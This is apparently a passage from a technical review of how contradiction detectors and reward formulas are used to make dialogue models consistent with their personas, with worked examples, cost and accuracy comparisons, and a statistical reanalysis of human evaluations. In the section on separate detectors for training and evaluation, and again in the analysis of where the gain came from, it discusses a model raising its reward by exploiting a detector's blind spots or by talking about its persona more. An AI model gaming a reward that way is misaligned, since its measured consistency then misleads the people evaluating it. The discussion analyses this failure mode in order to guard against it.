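The judges and the classifier disagree on contradiction. The judges found contradictions in 17.7% of the replies, which by the same reasoning would be 3.5% to 4.4% of the pairs. The classifier found them in 1.8% of the pairs, which suggests that it missed half or more. The comparison is inexact because the judges rated only 100 samples and also looked for contradictions with the earlier conversation, which the classifier never received. Even so, a classifier with 93.6% accuracy on the gold subset may miss a large share of the errors that people notice.

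### Combining the verdicts

With five persona facts, a classifier gives five verdicts on each reply, and researchers need a rule for turning them into one. For their evaluation, Song and colleagues used this rule:

1. If the reply entails any fact, count it as entailment.
2. Otherwise, if it contradicts any fact, count it as contradiction.
3. Otherwise, count it as neutral.

Suppose the 40-year-old car salesman says, "I sell cars, and at 50 I'm too old to change jobs." The reply entails the fact about his job and contradicts the fact about his age. Because the rule checks for entailment first, it counts the reply as entailment and leaves the contradiction out of the results. This conflicts with the researchers' own definition, under which a consistent reply contradicts no fact.

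The error makes models look more consistent than they are. It also helps some models more than others, since a reply that mentions several facts has more chances to get one right and another wrong. If training encourages a model to talk about its persona, the error could therefore hide some of the contradictions that result. Swapping the first two steps would fix it.

Welleck and colleagues gave contradiction priority. A reply's contradiction score is zero if the reply contradicts no fact, and otherwise it is the classifier's highest confidence among the contradicted facts. If the classifier is 84% confident that the reply contradicts the salesman's age, the reply scores 0.84, however well it describes his job.

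They used this score to move likely contradictions down the ranking of candidate replies. In a test about things the speaker has, such as pets, the share of top-ranked replies that contradicted the persona fell from 32.5% to 9.0%. The test somewhat favored this method because it identified contradictions using the same kind of triples that the classifier had learned from.

A third option is to offset contradictions against entailments. The automatic measure of Mesgar and colleagues subtracts the number of contradictions from the number of entailments and divides by the number of pairs. The salesman's reply and a remark about the weather then both score zero.

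Giving contradiction priority seems the best of the three for measuring consistency, but a single false alarm is enough to fail a reply, and every extra comparison adds another chance of one. If the classifier wrongly flags 3% of harmless pairs, and its errors are independent, a harmless reply has a 14% chance of failing against five facts and a 78% chance against 50 earlier statements. This makes it hard to extend the method from a short persona to a long conversation.

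### Checking a reply against the whole conversation

Nie and colleagues addressed the longer task with DECODE, a collection of dialogues that end in a contradiction. They gave online workers part of a conversation and asked them to continue it so that the last message contradicted something the same speaker had said. The workers wrote 17,713 such dialogues. For validation and testing, the researchers used only the 4,121 on which three other workers all agreed, and added an equal number of dialogues without contradictions.

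One way to detect contradictions with a classifier is to join all the earlier messages into a single text and compare the last message with that. Another is to pair the last message with each earlier message from the same speaker and take the highest probability of contradiction. When the two were compared, pairing worked better on conversations between people and chatbots, which differed from the training data. Pairing also identifies the earlier line that the reply contradicts.

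But pairing a speaker's lines ignores what the other speaker said. If someone answers "do you have kids?" with "yes, two", the answer alone doesn't mention children, so a later "I never wanted kids" doesn't contradict any single line. Pairing also can't find contradictions that need three statements, such as the spouse who died before the wedding.

Q², the method of Honovich and colleagues, checks a reply against a document. It picks a detail in the reply, generates a question that the detail would answer, and has a second model answer the question from the document. If the reply falsely claims that Sephora was founded in 1854, the question might be "When was Sephora founded?" The document gives 1969, which contradicts the reply. When the two answers use different words, an NLI classifier compares them. Q² can find a wrong detail in an otherwise accurate sentence, but only if it generates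 a question about that detail.

*VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to split each reply into separate claims, including those the reply takes for granted. For example, "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" makes a claim about what the speaker knew and takes for granted that embroidery is a needlework technique. The model checks each claim against a reference document and a list of claims from earlier turns. If it can't verify a claim, it labels the claim as contradicted, lacking evidence, a matter of opinion or experience, or an admission of not knowing. *VISTA* then adds verified claims and opinions to the list for the next turn.

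To test this on contradictions, the researchers took 500 dialogues, half of which contained a reply that contradicted an earlier one. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of warnings that are correct) with recall (the share of contradictions caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They compared VISTA with an LLM judge, meaning a large language model that simply receives the conversation and a prompt to assess it. The F1 scores, as percentages, were:

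| Model doing the checking | VISTA | VISTA plus the full conversation | LLM judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 42.7 | 67.0 |

The standard version did badly because claims lose their context when they are put on a list. For example, "The assistant's brother lives out of town" and "The assistant's brother lives in the city" could both be true of someone with two brothers, but in the conversation it was clear that both remarks were about the same brother. Adding the full conversation to the prompt raised every model's score, and GPT-5's rose the most.

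Llama scored 67.0 as a judge, but it flagged nearly every dialogue, and a program that flagged all of them would score 66.7 on this test. Among the other models, the step-by-step method beat the LLM judge for the three middling ones but not for GPT-5. Removing the list of earlier claims lowered GPT-5's score by only one point, while DeepSeek's fell from 72.7 to 50.0. Splitting a reply into claims may therefore be most useful when the checking model is cheap or weak.

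False alarms are a problem here too. For a separate study, Lewis and colleagues deliberately included 20 conversations in which VISTA, running on DeepSeek, had reported a contradiction. Human annotators labelled 888 claims from the whole sample of 140 conversations and found only eight contradictions, so at least 12 of the 20 reports seem to have been wrong.

### A running record of claims

*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) relies much less on a language model's judgement. It uses one only to turn each message into triples, much like those in Dialogue NLI, which it adds to a network of facts. Fixed rules then compare new triples with old ones about the same thing.

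The rules run in order of reliability. The first checks for a negation in one triple but not the other, and later ones check for opposites ("increases" and "decreases") and for different numbers. Other rules prevent unfair comparisons, such as between a statement and a piece of advice. Each triple records whether several values can be true at once, because a person can have two hobbies but only one age. Another filter excludes old facts that the user has asked to change.

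In one example, an assistant first says skipping breakfast slows metabolism, then three turns later says it has no effect on metabolic rate. The program matches "metabolic rate" to "metabolism" by similarity of meaning, finds the negation, and reports a contradiction with a confidence of 0.95. It also reports the two conflicting claims and the rule that applied, so a person can check the verdict.

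The method's average F1 over five kinds of error was 79.8%, compared with 60.4% for a GPT-4o judge that read the whole conversation. This is weak evidence, because the test had only six conversations, which the researchers wrote to exercise their own rules. GPT-4o was also already an old model in 2026. The method depends heavily on having a rule for each kind of error. Without the rule for numbers, its F1 on numerical contradictions fell from 71% to 49%, about the same as GPT-4o's 47%.

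The looser rules can penalize harmless remarks. In the breakfast example, the assistant also says that carbohydrates are a preferred fuel source. This contradicts nothing, but the program still lowers that turn's coherence score to 0.55. Under the researchers' rule, any turn below 0.60 should fail, although this one passes in their worked example.

### Subtle and implied contradictions

Many contradictions involve no negation, opposite or number. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on cases where an assistant shifts a qualifier, such as calling something the "primary factor" in one turn and "one of several factors" in a later one. The wording also changes, so a judge has to compare the meaning of the two claims.

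Each test item is a pair of conversations about the same document, one of which has a single flaw in one turn. The flaw is one of seven types, including self-contradiction. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the flawed turn and names the type of flaw, so it is much less likely to succeed by guessing.

The researchers don't report accuracy for self-contradiction alone, but their filtering gives some indication of it. They discarded any pair that all 21 judges got right or all got wrong. This removed only two of the 96 self-contradiction pairs that had passed the earlier checks, compared with 52 of 156 pairs for invented answers. So the judges disagreed on almost every subtle contradiction.

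The weaker judges often detected a flaw but labeled it "evasion", meaning that the assistant had avoided the question. If a training method rewards consistency and helpfulness separately, this mislabeling would apply the penalty to the wrong reward.

Implied conflicts seem harder still to detect. Wang and colleagues studied conflicts in what users say, rather than in a model's replies. In one example, a user asks for a trip for his wife and kids, then adds a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. They asked 16 language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to label such messages as normal, as an explicit change of plan or as an implicit conflict. On average, the models detected 25% of the implicit conflicts, and the best model detected 53%. The models often labelled the rest as normal. Detecting a model's own contradictions is a different task, but it can require the same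 kind of inference.

A specialized model may do better than a general one. After training on 2,487 purpose-made examples, the small model Qwen3.5-4B outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 on the researchers' full benchmark.

### Accuracy against cost

Cost matters more for training than for evaluation, because online reinforcement learning needs a score for every reply the model generates. Shil and Samui report that 1,000 turns cost $0.71 with their method and $27.10 with a GPT-4o judge that rereads the conversation each time. At those rates, scoring 100,000 replies would cost $71 with their method and $2,710 with the GPT-4o judge.

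VISTA is slow because it calls a model several times for each reply. Lewis and colleagues report that it takes between ten seconds and three minutes per dialogue, depending on the model. That is fine for a final evaluation but awkward inside a training loop. A BERT classifier is small enough to run thousands of comparisons with little compute, which helps explain why it was popular in the early experiments.

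A more expensive judge isn't always better. Tang and colleagues rated judges on the Elo scale from chess, treating each pair of conversations as an opponent. A 400-point advantage means ten-to-one odds of winning. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first at 1,959. Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, scored 1,695 at about $0.0023 per pair, less than a tenth of Gemini's price. Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 1,510, below the smaller Sonnet 4.6, and none of four rewritten prompts closed the gap.

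These detectors also fail in different ways, so the best choice depends on which errors matter. A pairwise classifier is adequate for catching a wrong age or job in a short persona. A running record suits numbers and reversals in a long conversation if the extraction is accurate, and it takes little computation and is easy to audit. Contradictions that depend on common sense or a shifted qualifier need a strong language model, which will still miss some. Asking the judge a narrow question helps, as it did with the recipes and the nut allergy.

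### Separate detectors for training and evaluation

The detector that provides the reward should not be the only measure of whether training worked. Training can raise the detector's score either by making replies more consistent or by steering the model towards errors that the detector misses, and the score doesn't show which happened.

Suppose a classifier doesn't connect having a husband with being married. If a character's persona mentions her husband and the dialogue model has her say "I'm not married yet", the classifier will label the reply neutral and the model won't lose any reward. If researchers evaluate the model with the same classifier, they will miss the error too.

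Song and colleagues trained their dialogue model with a BERT classifier and considered it unfair to evaluate with BERT again, so they used a different classifier, DIIN. They also had five people score 150 fact–reply pairs from each of DIIN's three categories. The scores broadly followed DIIN's labels, but only "more than half" of the pairs it had labelled as entailment got an average score that clearly supported the label.

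Mesgar and colleagues used the same BERT classifier for the reward and the automatic evaluation, so that evaluation alone would be weak evidence that consistency had improved. Their human evaluation makes the result credible, because the judges' verdicts played no part in the reward.

An evaluator that has no role in training can still be biased if it helped produce the material it is judging. GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations for Tang and colleagues and ranked second of the 21 judges. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a new set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed.

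Using a different model is therefore only a partial safeguard. BERT and DIIN differ in design, but both appear to have been trained on Dialogue NLI, which defines entailment loosely and contains many swapped objects. They scored almost the same on its test set, 89.14% and 88.84%, and may well make some of the same mistakes. A classifier trained on other conversations, such as those in DECODE, would be a more independent check, and human readers would be better still.

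## Turning the detector into a reward

To reward a model for consistency, researchers have to combine a classifier's outputs for separate persona facts into a single score for the whole reply. Song and colleagues were apparently the first to use an NLI classifier to reward a model that writes its own replies, rather than to rank ready-made ones. Mesgar and colleagues later combined the outputs differently and used different additional rewards to keep the model's replies humanlike.

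### The two formulas

Suppose a persona has n facts. Let E₁ … Eₙ be the classifier's probabilities that the reply entails each fact, and C₁ … Cₙ its probabilities that the reply contradicts each fact. Song and colleagues take the highest of each:

consistency = max(E₁ … Eₙ) − max(C₁ … Cₙ)

They then mix this with a naturalness score, which is a second classifier's probability that a human wrote the reply:

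reward = 0.4 × naturalness + 0.6 × consistency

The naturalness classifier is adversarial. It learns to tell human replies from the dialogue model's, and the model receives a reward for replies that the classifier labels as human. As the model improves, the researchers retrain the classifier on the model's latest replies. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) used this method to generate poems, speeches and music, and *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) applied it to conversation.

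The consistency classifier stays fixed during training because nobody has labelled the model's new replies as entailing or contradicting the persona. Human replies can provide fresh examples of natural writing, but not these labels.

The classifier behind the naturalness score takes only the reply as input, not the message it answers, so a human-sounding reply to a different question could score well. Song and colleagues tried adding the message, but this did not noticeably improve the classifier's accuracy.

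Mesgar and colleagues average over the facts instead of taking the highest values:

consistency = mean(E₁ … Eₙ) − β × mean(C₁ … Cₙ)

They set β to 2, so a contradiction costs twice as much as an entailment earns. Their reasoning is that a reply which entails nothing may be perfectly acceptable, while a contradiction is a serious error. They add three other sub-rewards, or components of the total:

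- Similarity to the last message. BERT turns the reply and the message into lists of numbers, and the sub-reward is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way.
- Fluency. A language model fine-tuned on PersonaChat messages computes the average loss per token of the reply. The sub-reward is (4 − loss) / 4, with any loss above 4 counted as 4. The researchers chose 4 because it was the worst loss among the replies their model wrote before reinforcement learning, on a development set.
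- Non-repetition. This is 1 minus the share of tokens that repeat the one just before.

The full reward is

reward = 0.40 × consistency + 0.16 × similarity + 0.22 × fluency + 0.22 × non-repetition

The researchers chose these weights by trying about 30 combinations on held-out dialogues and keeping the one whose replies shared the most words with the human replies. They did not tune the weights for consistency. The exact values probably don't matter much, since a rounder set (0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20) scored 20.57 for word overlap, against 20.75 for the chosen set.

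### A worked example

Take the 40-year-old car salesman again, with his five facts, and the message "hi, want to be friends?" Three possible replies are:

- "i'd love to be friends. i'm 50 years old" (contradicts his age)
- "sure, how is your day going?" (neutral)
- "sure, i am 40, i can tell you about myself" (entails his age)

All the probabilities here are invented. Suppose the classifier is 90% confident that the first reply contradicts his age and that the third entails it, and gives 2% to every other entailment and contradiction. To isolate the effect of consistency, suppose also that all three replies score 0.70 for naturalness, 0.60 for similarity, 0.50 for fluency and 1 for non-repetition.

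For the contradicting reply, the first formula gives a consistency score of 0.02 − 0.90 = −0.88 and a reward of 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × (−0.88) = −0.25. In the second formula, the mean contradiction is (0.90 + 4 × 0.02) / 5 = 0.196, so the consistency score is 0.02 − 2 × 0.196 = −0.37, which gives a reward of 0.40 × (−0.37) + 0.16 × 0.60 + 0.22 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 1 = 0.28.

| | Contradicting | Neutral | Entailing |
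| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Song and colleagues: consistency | −0.88 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Song and colleagues: full reward | −0.25 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Mesgar and colleagues: consistency | −0.37 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Mesgar and colleagues: full reward | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Both formulas rank the replies in the same order, with the entailing reply above the neutral one. Yet the neutral reply, which asks a new friend about their day, is reasonable and meets Song and colleagues' own definition of consistency. The bonus for entailment is deliberate, because without it "I don't know" would be a safe answer to everything. But it also encourages the model to talk about its persona, so the reward measures more than the absence of contradictions.

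How much the model gains by stating persona facts depends on how often it gets them right. Suppose it can either say something neutral or state a persona fact, and that it states facts correctly with probability p. In the first formula, a correct statement gains as much reward as a wrong one loses, so stating a fact raises the average reward whenever p is above one half. In the second, a wrong statement loses β times as much as a correct one gains, so p must be above β / (1 + β), which is two thirds when β is 2. A model that is right 70% of the time would then get a higher average reward by bringing up its persona at every opportunity, even though 30% of those remarks would be contradictions.

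The formulas also differ on replies that mix a correct fact with a contradiction, such as "I sell cars, and at 50 I'm too old to change jobs." If the classifier is 90% confident of both the entailment and the contradiction, the first formula gives a consistency score of zero, the same as for the neutral reply. The second gives −0.20, which seems better, but it adds up every fact in the reply, so two correct facts exactly cancel one contradiction, and each further correct fact adds 0.18. Under the first formula, a model gains nothing by mentioning a second correct fact.

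Averaging has another drawback, which is that a single contradiction counts for less as the persona grows. With the same invented probabilities, the contradicting reply scores as follows:

| Facts in the persona | Consistency, using maximums | Consistency, using means | Loss of full reward compared with the neutral reply, using means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | −0.88 | −0.37 | 0.14 |
| 10 | −0.88 | −0.20 | 0.07 |
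| 50 | −0.88 | −0.06 | 0.01 |

With fifty facts, a slight gain in fluency would offset the penalty for giving the wrong age. This hardly mattered for PersonaChat's short personas, but it would matter when checking replies against a long conversation. Taking the maximum keeps the penalty from being diluted but causes more false alarms.

### From a reward to an update

The next step is to change the model so that it earns more reward on average. For a given context s, the average reward is

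J = Σ P(r | s) × R(r, s)

where the sum runs over every possible reply r. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities. It therefore needs the gradient of J, written ∇J, which gives the direction in which to move the parameters. The reward of a particular sentence doesn't depend on the parameters, so only the probabilities change:

∇J = Σ R(r, s) × ∇P(r | s)

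No computer can sum over every possible reply. But ∇P is equal to P × ∇log P, by the ordinary rule for differentiating a logarithm, and substituting this gives

∇J = Σ P(r | s) × R(r, s) × ∇log P(r | s)

This is an average over the model's possible replies, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one. Training can therefore estimate the gradient by sampling some replies, scoring each one, multiplying its score by ∇log P, and averaging the results. This is the policy gradient method, and its simplest version is REINFORCE.

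The estimate is right on average but noisy, because training samples only a few replies to each message. The policy in the earlier example gives the 40-year-old reply 30% of the time and the 50-year-old reply 70%. Under the second formula, these replies earn rewards of 0.49 and 0.28. The model keeps an internal score for each reply, which softmax turns into a probability. When the model writes the 40-year-old reply, the policy gradient pushes that reply's score up by 0.49 × 0.7 = 0.34. When it writes the 50-year-old reply, the gradient pushes the 40-year-old reply's score down by 0.28 × 0.3 = 0.08. So 70% of the updates go the wrong way, because a contradiction still earns a positive reward. Over many samples, the average push is +0.044, which is in the right direction but smaller than either individual push.

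The standard fix is to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, here 0.34. The 40-year-old reply is now 0.15 better than average and the 50-year-old reply 0.06 worse. The two pushes on the 40-year-old reply become +0.10 and +0.02, so every update makes it more likely, and their average is still +0.044. Lambert explains that a baseline that doesn't depend on the chosen action can reduce the noise without changing the expected gradient.

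Even with a baseline, a finished reply gets one score for all its words. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same number multiplies every token's term. If "i'd love to be friends. i'm 50 years old" scores below average, training lowers the probability of "friends" along with that of "50". Li, Monroe and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "what's your name" with "I don't know". The word "I" gets the same penalty as the rest, even though a good answer could also start with "I", as in "I am John".

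These errors also tend to average out, because "friends" appears in good replies too. But that takes many samples, so researchers have tried to identify more precisely which words to penalize.

### Rollouts

To estimate how promising an unfinished reply is, Song and colleagues have the model complete it five times after each word. The reward function scores these completions, called rollouts, and their average score becomes the score for that word.

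Suppose the model has written "i'd love to be friends. i'm" and two of the five completions give his age as 40 and three as 50. With the rewards from the worked example, the average reward is (2 × 0.81 + 3 × (−0.25)) / 5 = 0.17. If the next word is "50", every completion contradicts the persona and the average drops to −0.25. Training then slightly raises the probability of "i'm" and lowers that of the mistaken word, "50".

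Rollouts take a lot of computation. Li, Monroe and colleagues also used five per token, so a reply of 20 tokens needed 100 complete sequences. A batch of 128 examples took about a minute on one graphics processor, so they split the work across eight. They also tried training a classifier to score unfinished replies directly. This was much faster but made the classifier less accurate, and they preferred rollouts when time allowed.

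Five completions may also be too similar to give a good estimate. Song and colleagues therefore start each completion with a different one of the five most probable next words and sample the rest of it. However, this seems to give an unlikely next word the same weight as a likely one, so the average is no longer quite the policy's expected reward.

Both teams found that training with rewards alone was unstable. In the experiments by Li, Monroe and colleagues, the model's ability to predict human text collapsed after a few hours. They explain that a low reward marks a reply as bad but doesn't provide a good one to learn from, and that once the model's replies have gone wrong, it is very unlikely to produce a good one by chance. To solve this, both teams alternated the reward updates with ordinary supervised training on human replies.

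### Actor-critic

Mesgar and colleagues sample only one reply and train a second component, the critic, to predict its reward. (The dialogue model is the actor.) At each token, the critic takes the dialogue model's internal representation of the text so far and multiplies it by a list of learned weights to produce a prediction. The update for the token at position k is then proportional to

(actual reward − critic's prediction at k) × ∇log P(tokenₖ)

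The critic learns by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the actual rewards. It receives five updates for every update to the dialogue model.

This works as a baseline that changes along the reply. Suppose the critic predicts an average reward of 0.34 through "i'd love to be friends. i'm" and 0.28 once "50" is added. If the finished reply gets 0.28, each word up to and including "50" gets 0.28 − 0.34 = −0.06. The words after it get zero, because the predicted reward had already dropped to 0.28 when the model wrote them. The critic therefore removes the penalty from words after the mistake, but the words before it are still penalized.

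This describes the usual design, in which the critic predicts the reward from the earlier tokens only. In the formula printed by Mesgar and colleagues, the critic's input also includes token k. This may just be loose notation, but taken literally it would be a flaw, because a good critic would predict a low reward as soon as its input included "50", and the one word at fault would get almost no penalty.

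Their actor-critic training converged faster than REINFORCE with the same settings, and the reward fluctuated less. It also needs only one scored reply instead of the about one hundred that rollouts need, which matters when scoring each reply requires running BERT once for every persona fact.

Researchers training large language models have since revived the debate over whether to use rollouts or critics. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used for much early training on human feedback, has a critic. *VinePPO* (2024) found that PPO's critic was biased on mathematics problems and replaced it with rollouts from intermediate points. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a standard algorithm, has no critic. It samples several replies to the same prompt, uses their average reward as the baseline, and gives every token in a reply the same credit.

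*Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey et al., 2026) argues that researchers gave up on critics too soon. Its method lets a critic replace the final reward only on problems where the critic's predictions have proved accurate, and the critic scores text in chunks of 10,000 tokens. When used to train a small model to write olympiad proofs, the method beat GRPO's best score with 2.5 times less compute to generate text.

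Most of this matters less for chat because replies are short. Mesgar and colleagues cap them at 20 tokens, so one of those chunks is as long as 500 full-length replies. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment methods, Zhang (2026) calls a single score for the whole output crude but workable when outputs are short. Abdulhai and colleagues treat each complete reply as one action when they train large models for consistency with PPO.

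### Results with the highest-score formula

Song and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, an older design than today's language models, and compared it with six other models on PersonaChat. A separate NLI classifier labelled the replies. The table leaves out two of the weaker models, and its last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Replies from | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment as a share of non-neutral replies |
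| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 48.00% | 1.16% | 50.84% | 98% |
| Same type of network, supervised only | 13.27% | 12.19% | 74.54% | 52% |
| REGS (adversarial reward and rollouts, no NLI) | 14.08% | 10.83% | 75.09% | 57% |
| Transformer | 14.20% | 9.00% | 76.80% | 61% |
| DeepCopy | 14.62% | 12.17% | 73.21% | 55% |
| With NLI reward | 19.07% | 5.56% | 75.37% | 77% |

The model trained with the NLI reward had a higher entailment rate than the best competitor on that measure (DeepCopy, 14.62%) and a lower contradiction rate than the best competitor on that one (the Transformer, 9.00%). REGS, the method of Li, Monroe and colleagues, is a more informative comparison because it already has the rollouts and the naturalness reward, and the main thing it lacks is the NLI classifier. The new model contradicted its persona about half as often as REGS did.

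It did so without talking about its persona more than the others did. About a quarter of its replies either entailed or contradicted a fact, the same as for REGS and the supervised network, but a larger share of those replies entailed one. The researchers' counting rule hides contradictions in replies that also entail a fact, but the stable share of neutral replies suggests that this didn't produce the gain.

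The classifier's accuracy mattered surprisingly little. BERT got 89% of Dialogue NLI's test pairs right, while a simpler classifier got 81%. With the simpler classifier in place of BERT, entailment was 18.71% and contradiction 5.93%.

Human evaluation didn't confirm the gain in consistency. Song and colleagues' judges labelled most of the sampled replies neutral, and the differences between models weren't statistically significant. The judges did rate the new model's replies highest for overall quality, at 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 2, against 1.12 for the Transformer and 1.08 for REGS.

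### Results with the average formula

Mesgar and colleagues began with a much better model, TransferTransfo. It was built on the first GPT and had come first in the automatic evaluation and second in the human evaluation of a 2018 competition with 26 entrants. They fine-tuned it on PersonaChat's human replies, then trained it further with their reward. Seven judges compared the fine-tuned version with the reward-trained version on 100 samples, each with a persona, a conversation and both replies.

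| | Before reinforcement learning | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier: entailment (% of fact–reply pairs) | 11.14 | 14.81 | +3.67 |
| Classifier: contradiction | 1.82 | 1.75 | −0.07 |
| Classifier: neutral | 87.04 | 83.43 | −3.61 |
| Judges: consistent (% of replies) | 43.71 | 52.71 | +9.00 |
| Judges: contradicting | 17.71 | 14.00 | −3.71 |
| Judges: neutral | 38.58 | 33.29 | −5.29 |
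| Judges: semantic plausibility (1 to 5) | 3.33 | 3.50 | +0.17 |

The paper gives the first gain as 3.41 points, which must be a misprint. The difference between 14.81 and 11.14 is 3.67, which also fits the rise in the paper's combined score (entailments minus contradictions) from 9.32 to 13.06.

According to the classifier, entailments rose by a third, but contradictions fell by only 0.07 points, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance even across tens of thousands of pairs. The judges' figures are more encouraging, and they matter more because the classifier also supplied the reward, but they come from a small sample.

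### One hundred samples or seven hundred judgements

Seven judges scoring 100 samples make 700 judgements for each version of the model. The sampling error depends on which of those numbers is the effective sample size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, discusses a similar problem with test questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. A group counts as one observation if its scores always agree, but each score counts separately if they are unrelated. Ignoring the grouping made the sampling error on one popular benchmark look a third of its actual size.

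Mesgar and colleagues report how labels changed between the two versions, so we can estimate the error for each change directly. We calculated the 95% margins of error below assuming that each judge labelled both replies to a sample.

| Change | Margin if all 700 judgements are independent | Margin if the judges always agree (100 observations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent: +9.0 points | ±5.0 | ±13.2 |
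| Contradicting: −3.7 points | ±3.5 | ±9.3 |

The truth is somewhere in between, because people reading the same reply agree some of the time. If the correlation between two judges on a sample is ρ, the 700 judgements are equivalent to about 700 / (1 + 6ρ) independent ones. The rise in consistent replies is statistically significant only if ρ is below about 0.38. The paper doesn't report agreement, but the judges in the other study, who rated quality, had agreement scores between 0.42 and 0.54. Those scores use a different measure and come from a different task, but they suggest that even the 9-point gain is borderline. The fall in contradictions is significant only if ρ is below 0.02, so almost any agreement between the judges would make it non-significant.

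The reward may still have affected contradictions. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) warns that human evaluations are often inconclusive because they collect too few judgements, not because the models are equally good. By his rule of thumb, a 90% chance of detecting differences of this size would require roughly 630 independent judgements for the gain in consistent replies and 1,900 for the fall in contradictions.

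The seven judges could have produced a much more precise result if they had each labelled different samples. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, rating more items gives more stable rankings than rating the same items repeatedly.

The improvement in plausibility is harder to assess because the paper doesn't report how much the ratings varied. Mesgar and colleagues conclude only that the two versions are on a par, which is reasonable. There is at least no sign that the judges found the replies worse.

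### Where the gain came from

Training also made some consistent replies contradictory. Where the judges had called the earlier model's reply consistent, they called the new one contradictory 14.82% of the time. Overall, training removed contradictions from about 13% of the judgements and introduced them in about 10%.

Mesgar and colleagues instead emphasize that 52.48% of the contradictory replies became consistent. But 52.71% of all the new replies were consistent, so a reply that replaced a contradiction was no more likely to be consistent than any other. Likewise, 14.82% is close to the overall rate of contradiction, 14.00%. Whether a new reply was consistent had little to do with whether the old one was. Some replies would change category even if the same model answered twice, since it picks its words partly at random, and the study didn't measure how many. The 14.82% therefore doesn't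 measure how much damage the reward did.

The net changes suggest that the model improved mainly by stating persona facts more often. In the classifier's results, a fall in neutral pairs accounts for 3.61 points of the 3.67-point rise in entailments. In the judges' results, a fall in neutral replies accounts for 5.29 points of the 9-point rise in consistent replies, and a fall in contradictions accounts for the rest. The model also became somewhat more accurate. Among replies that the judges didn't call neutral, the share that were consistent rose from 71% to 79%.

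This is unsurprising given the reward formula. The classifier initially found contradictions in only 1.82% of pairs, so with β at 2, eliminating all of them would have raised the average consistency score by about 0.036. Increasing entailments from 11.14% to 14.81% of pairs raised it by 0.037, and mentioning one's job more often is presumably much easier than avoiding every contradiction.

The break-even points also help explain why the two studies came out differently. The supervised version of the network that Song and colleagues used was right in only 52% of its non-neutral replies, barely above the one half at which talking about the persona starts to raise the expected reward. It could therefore gain much more by getting the facts right than by saying more about itself. In the study by Mesgar and colleagues, the classifier found six entailments for every contradiction, so 86% of the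 non-neutral replies were correct, well above the break-even point of two thirds. The studies also differ in their models and training, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

If it is right, a higher β would have changed what the model learned. Based on the classifier's labels, β would have had to exceed about 6 for an average persona statement to lower the model's reward. Based on the judges' labels, 2.5 would have been enough, because the judges found many more contradictions. Even a large penalty can be too weak if the classifier misses most of the errors.

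## Learning from labelled replies

Song and colleagues and Mesgar and colleagues had the model write new replies throughout training and used a classifier to score them. Shea and Yu argue against this. Writing replies is slow because the model produces them one token at a time, whereas it can process an existing reply in a single pass. Scoring them also requires more than one accurate critic. A model trained on a consistency score alone can drift into incoherent text, so it also needs rewards for fluency and naturalness.

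Mixing in supervised training, as Song and colleagues did, also helps. But Pang and He (2020) point out in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* that this keeps the model near its starting point, so the gains are often small.

Offline training instead uses a fixed set of labelled replies. Replies written by people are already fluent, so the labels only have to cover consistency. Shea and Yu trained the three-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3 this way in about 36 hours on two graphics processors. However, the set never grows, and its contradictions may differ from the ones the model would make.

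### Building the labelled set

Shea and Yu combined PersonaChat with Dialogue NLI, whose sentences come from PersonaChat's personas and conversations. They used pairs that matched a persona fact with a line from a conversation, and processed each pair as follows:

1. Find the line in PersonaChat. The speaker's persona and the earlier messages become the context, and the line becomes the reply.
2. Add the persona fact from the pair to the speaker's persona.
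3. Remove any of the speaker's other facts that might clash with the new one.
4. Label the reply +1 if the pair is an entailment and −1 if it is a contradiction. Discard neutral pairs.

Suppose a person playing the 40-year-old car salesman wrote "i am 40", and Dialogue NLI pairs this line with "i am 50" as a contradiction. Adding "i am 50" to the persona makes the reply inconsistent, but the original age must be removed so that the persona doesn't give two ages. The same reply can be a good example with one persona and a bad example with another, so the model has to use the persona to tell them apart.

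This produced about 42,000 labelled replies. Discarding the neutral ones lost nothing, since a reward of zero has no effect on the model.

Shea and Yu describe their labels as human-annotated, unlike a classifier's noisy predictions, but this is only partly true because software derived Dialogue NLI's labels from triples that people wrote. In one of their examples, the persona includes "i was born in london" and the reply, labelled −1, includes "i grew up in a very small town." The label seems to be based on the London fact, since nothing else in the persona appears to conflict with the reply, yet someone born in London could easily have grown up elsewhere.

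### Importance weights

For each token of a reply, the update is

reward × weight × ∇log P(token)

If the reward and the weight are both 1, this is ordinary supervised training. A reward of −1 reverses the update, so the token becomes less likely.

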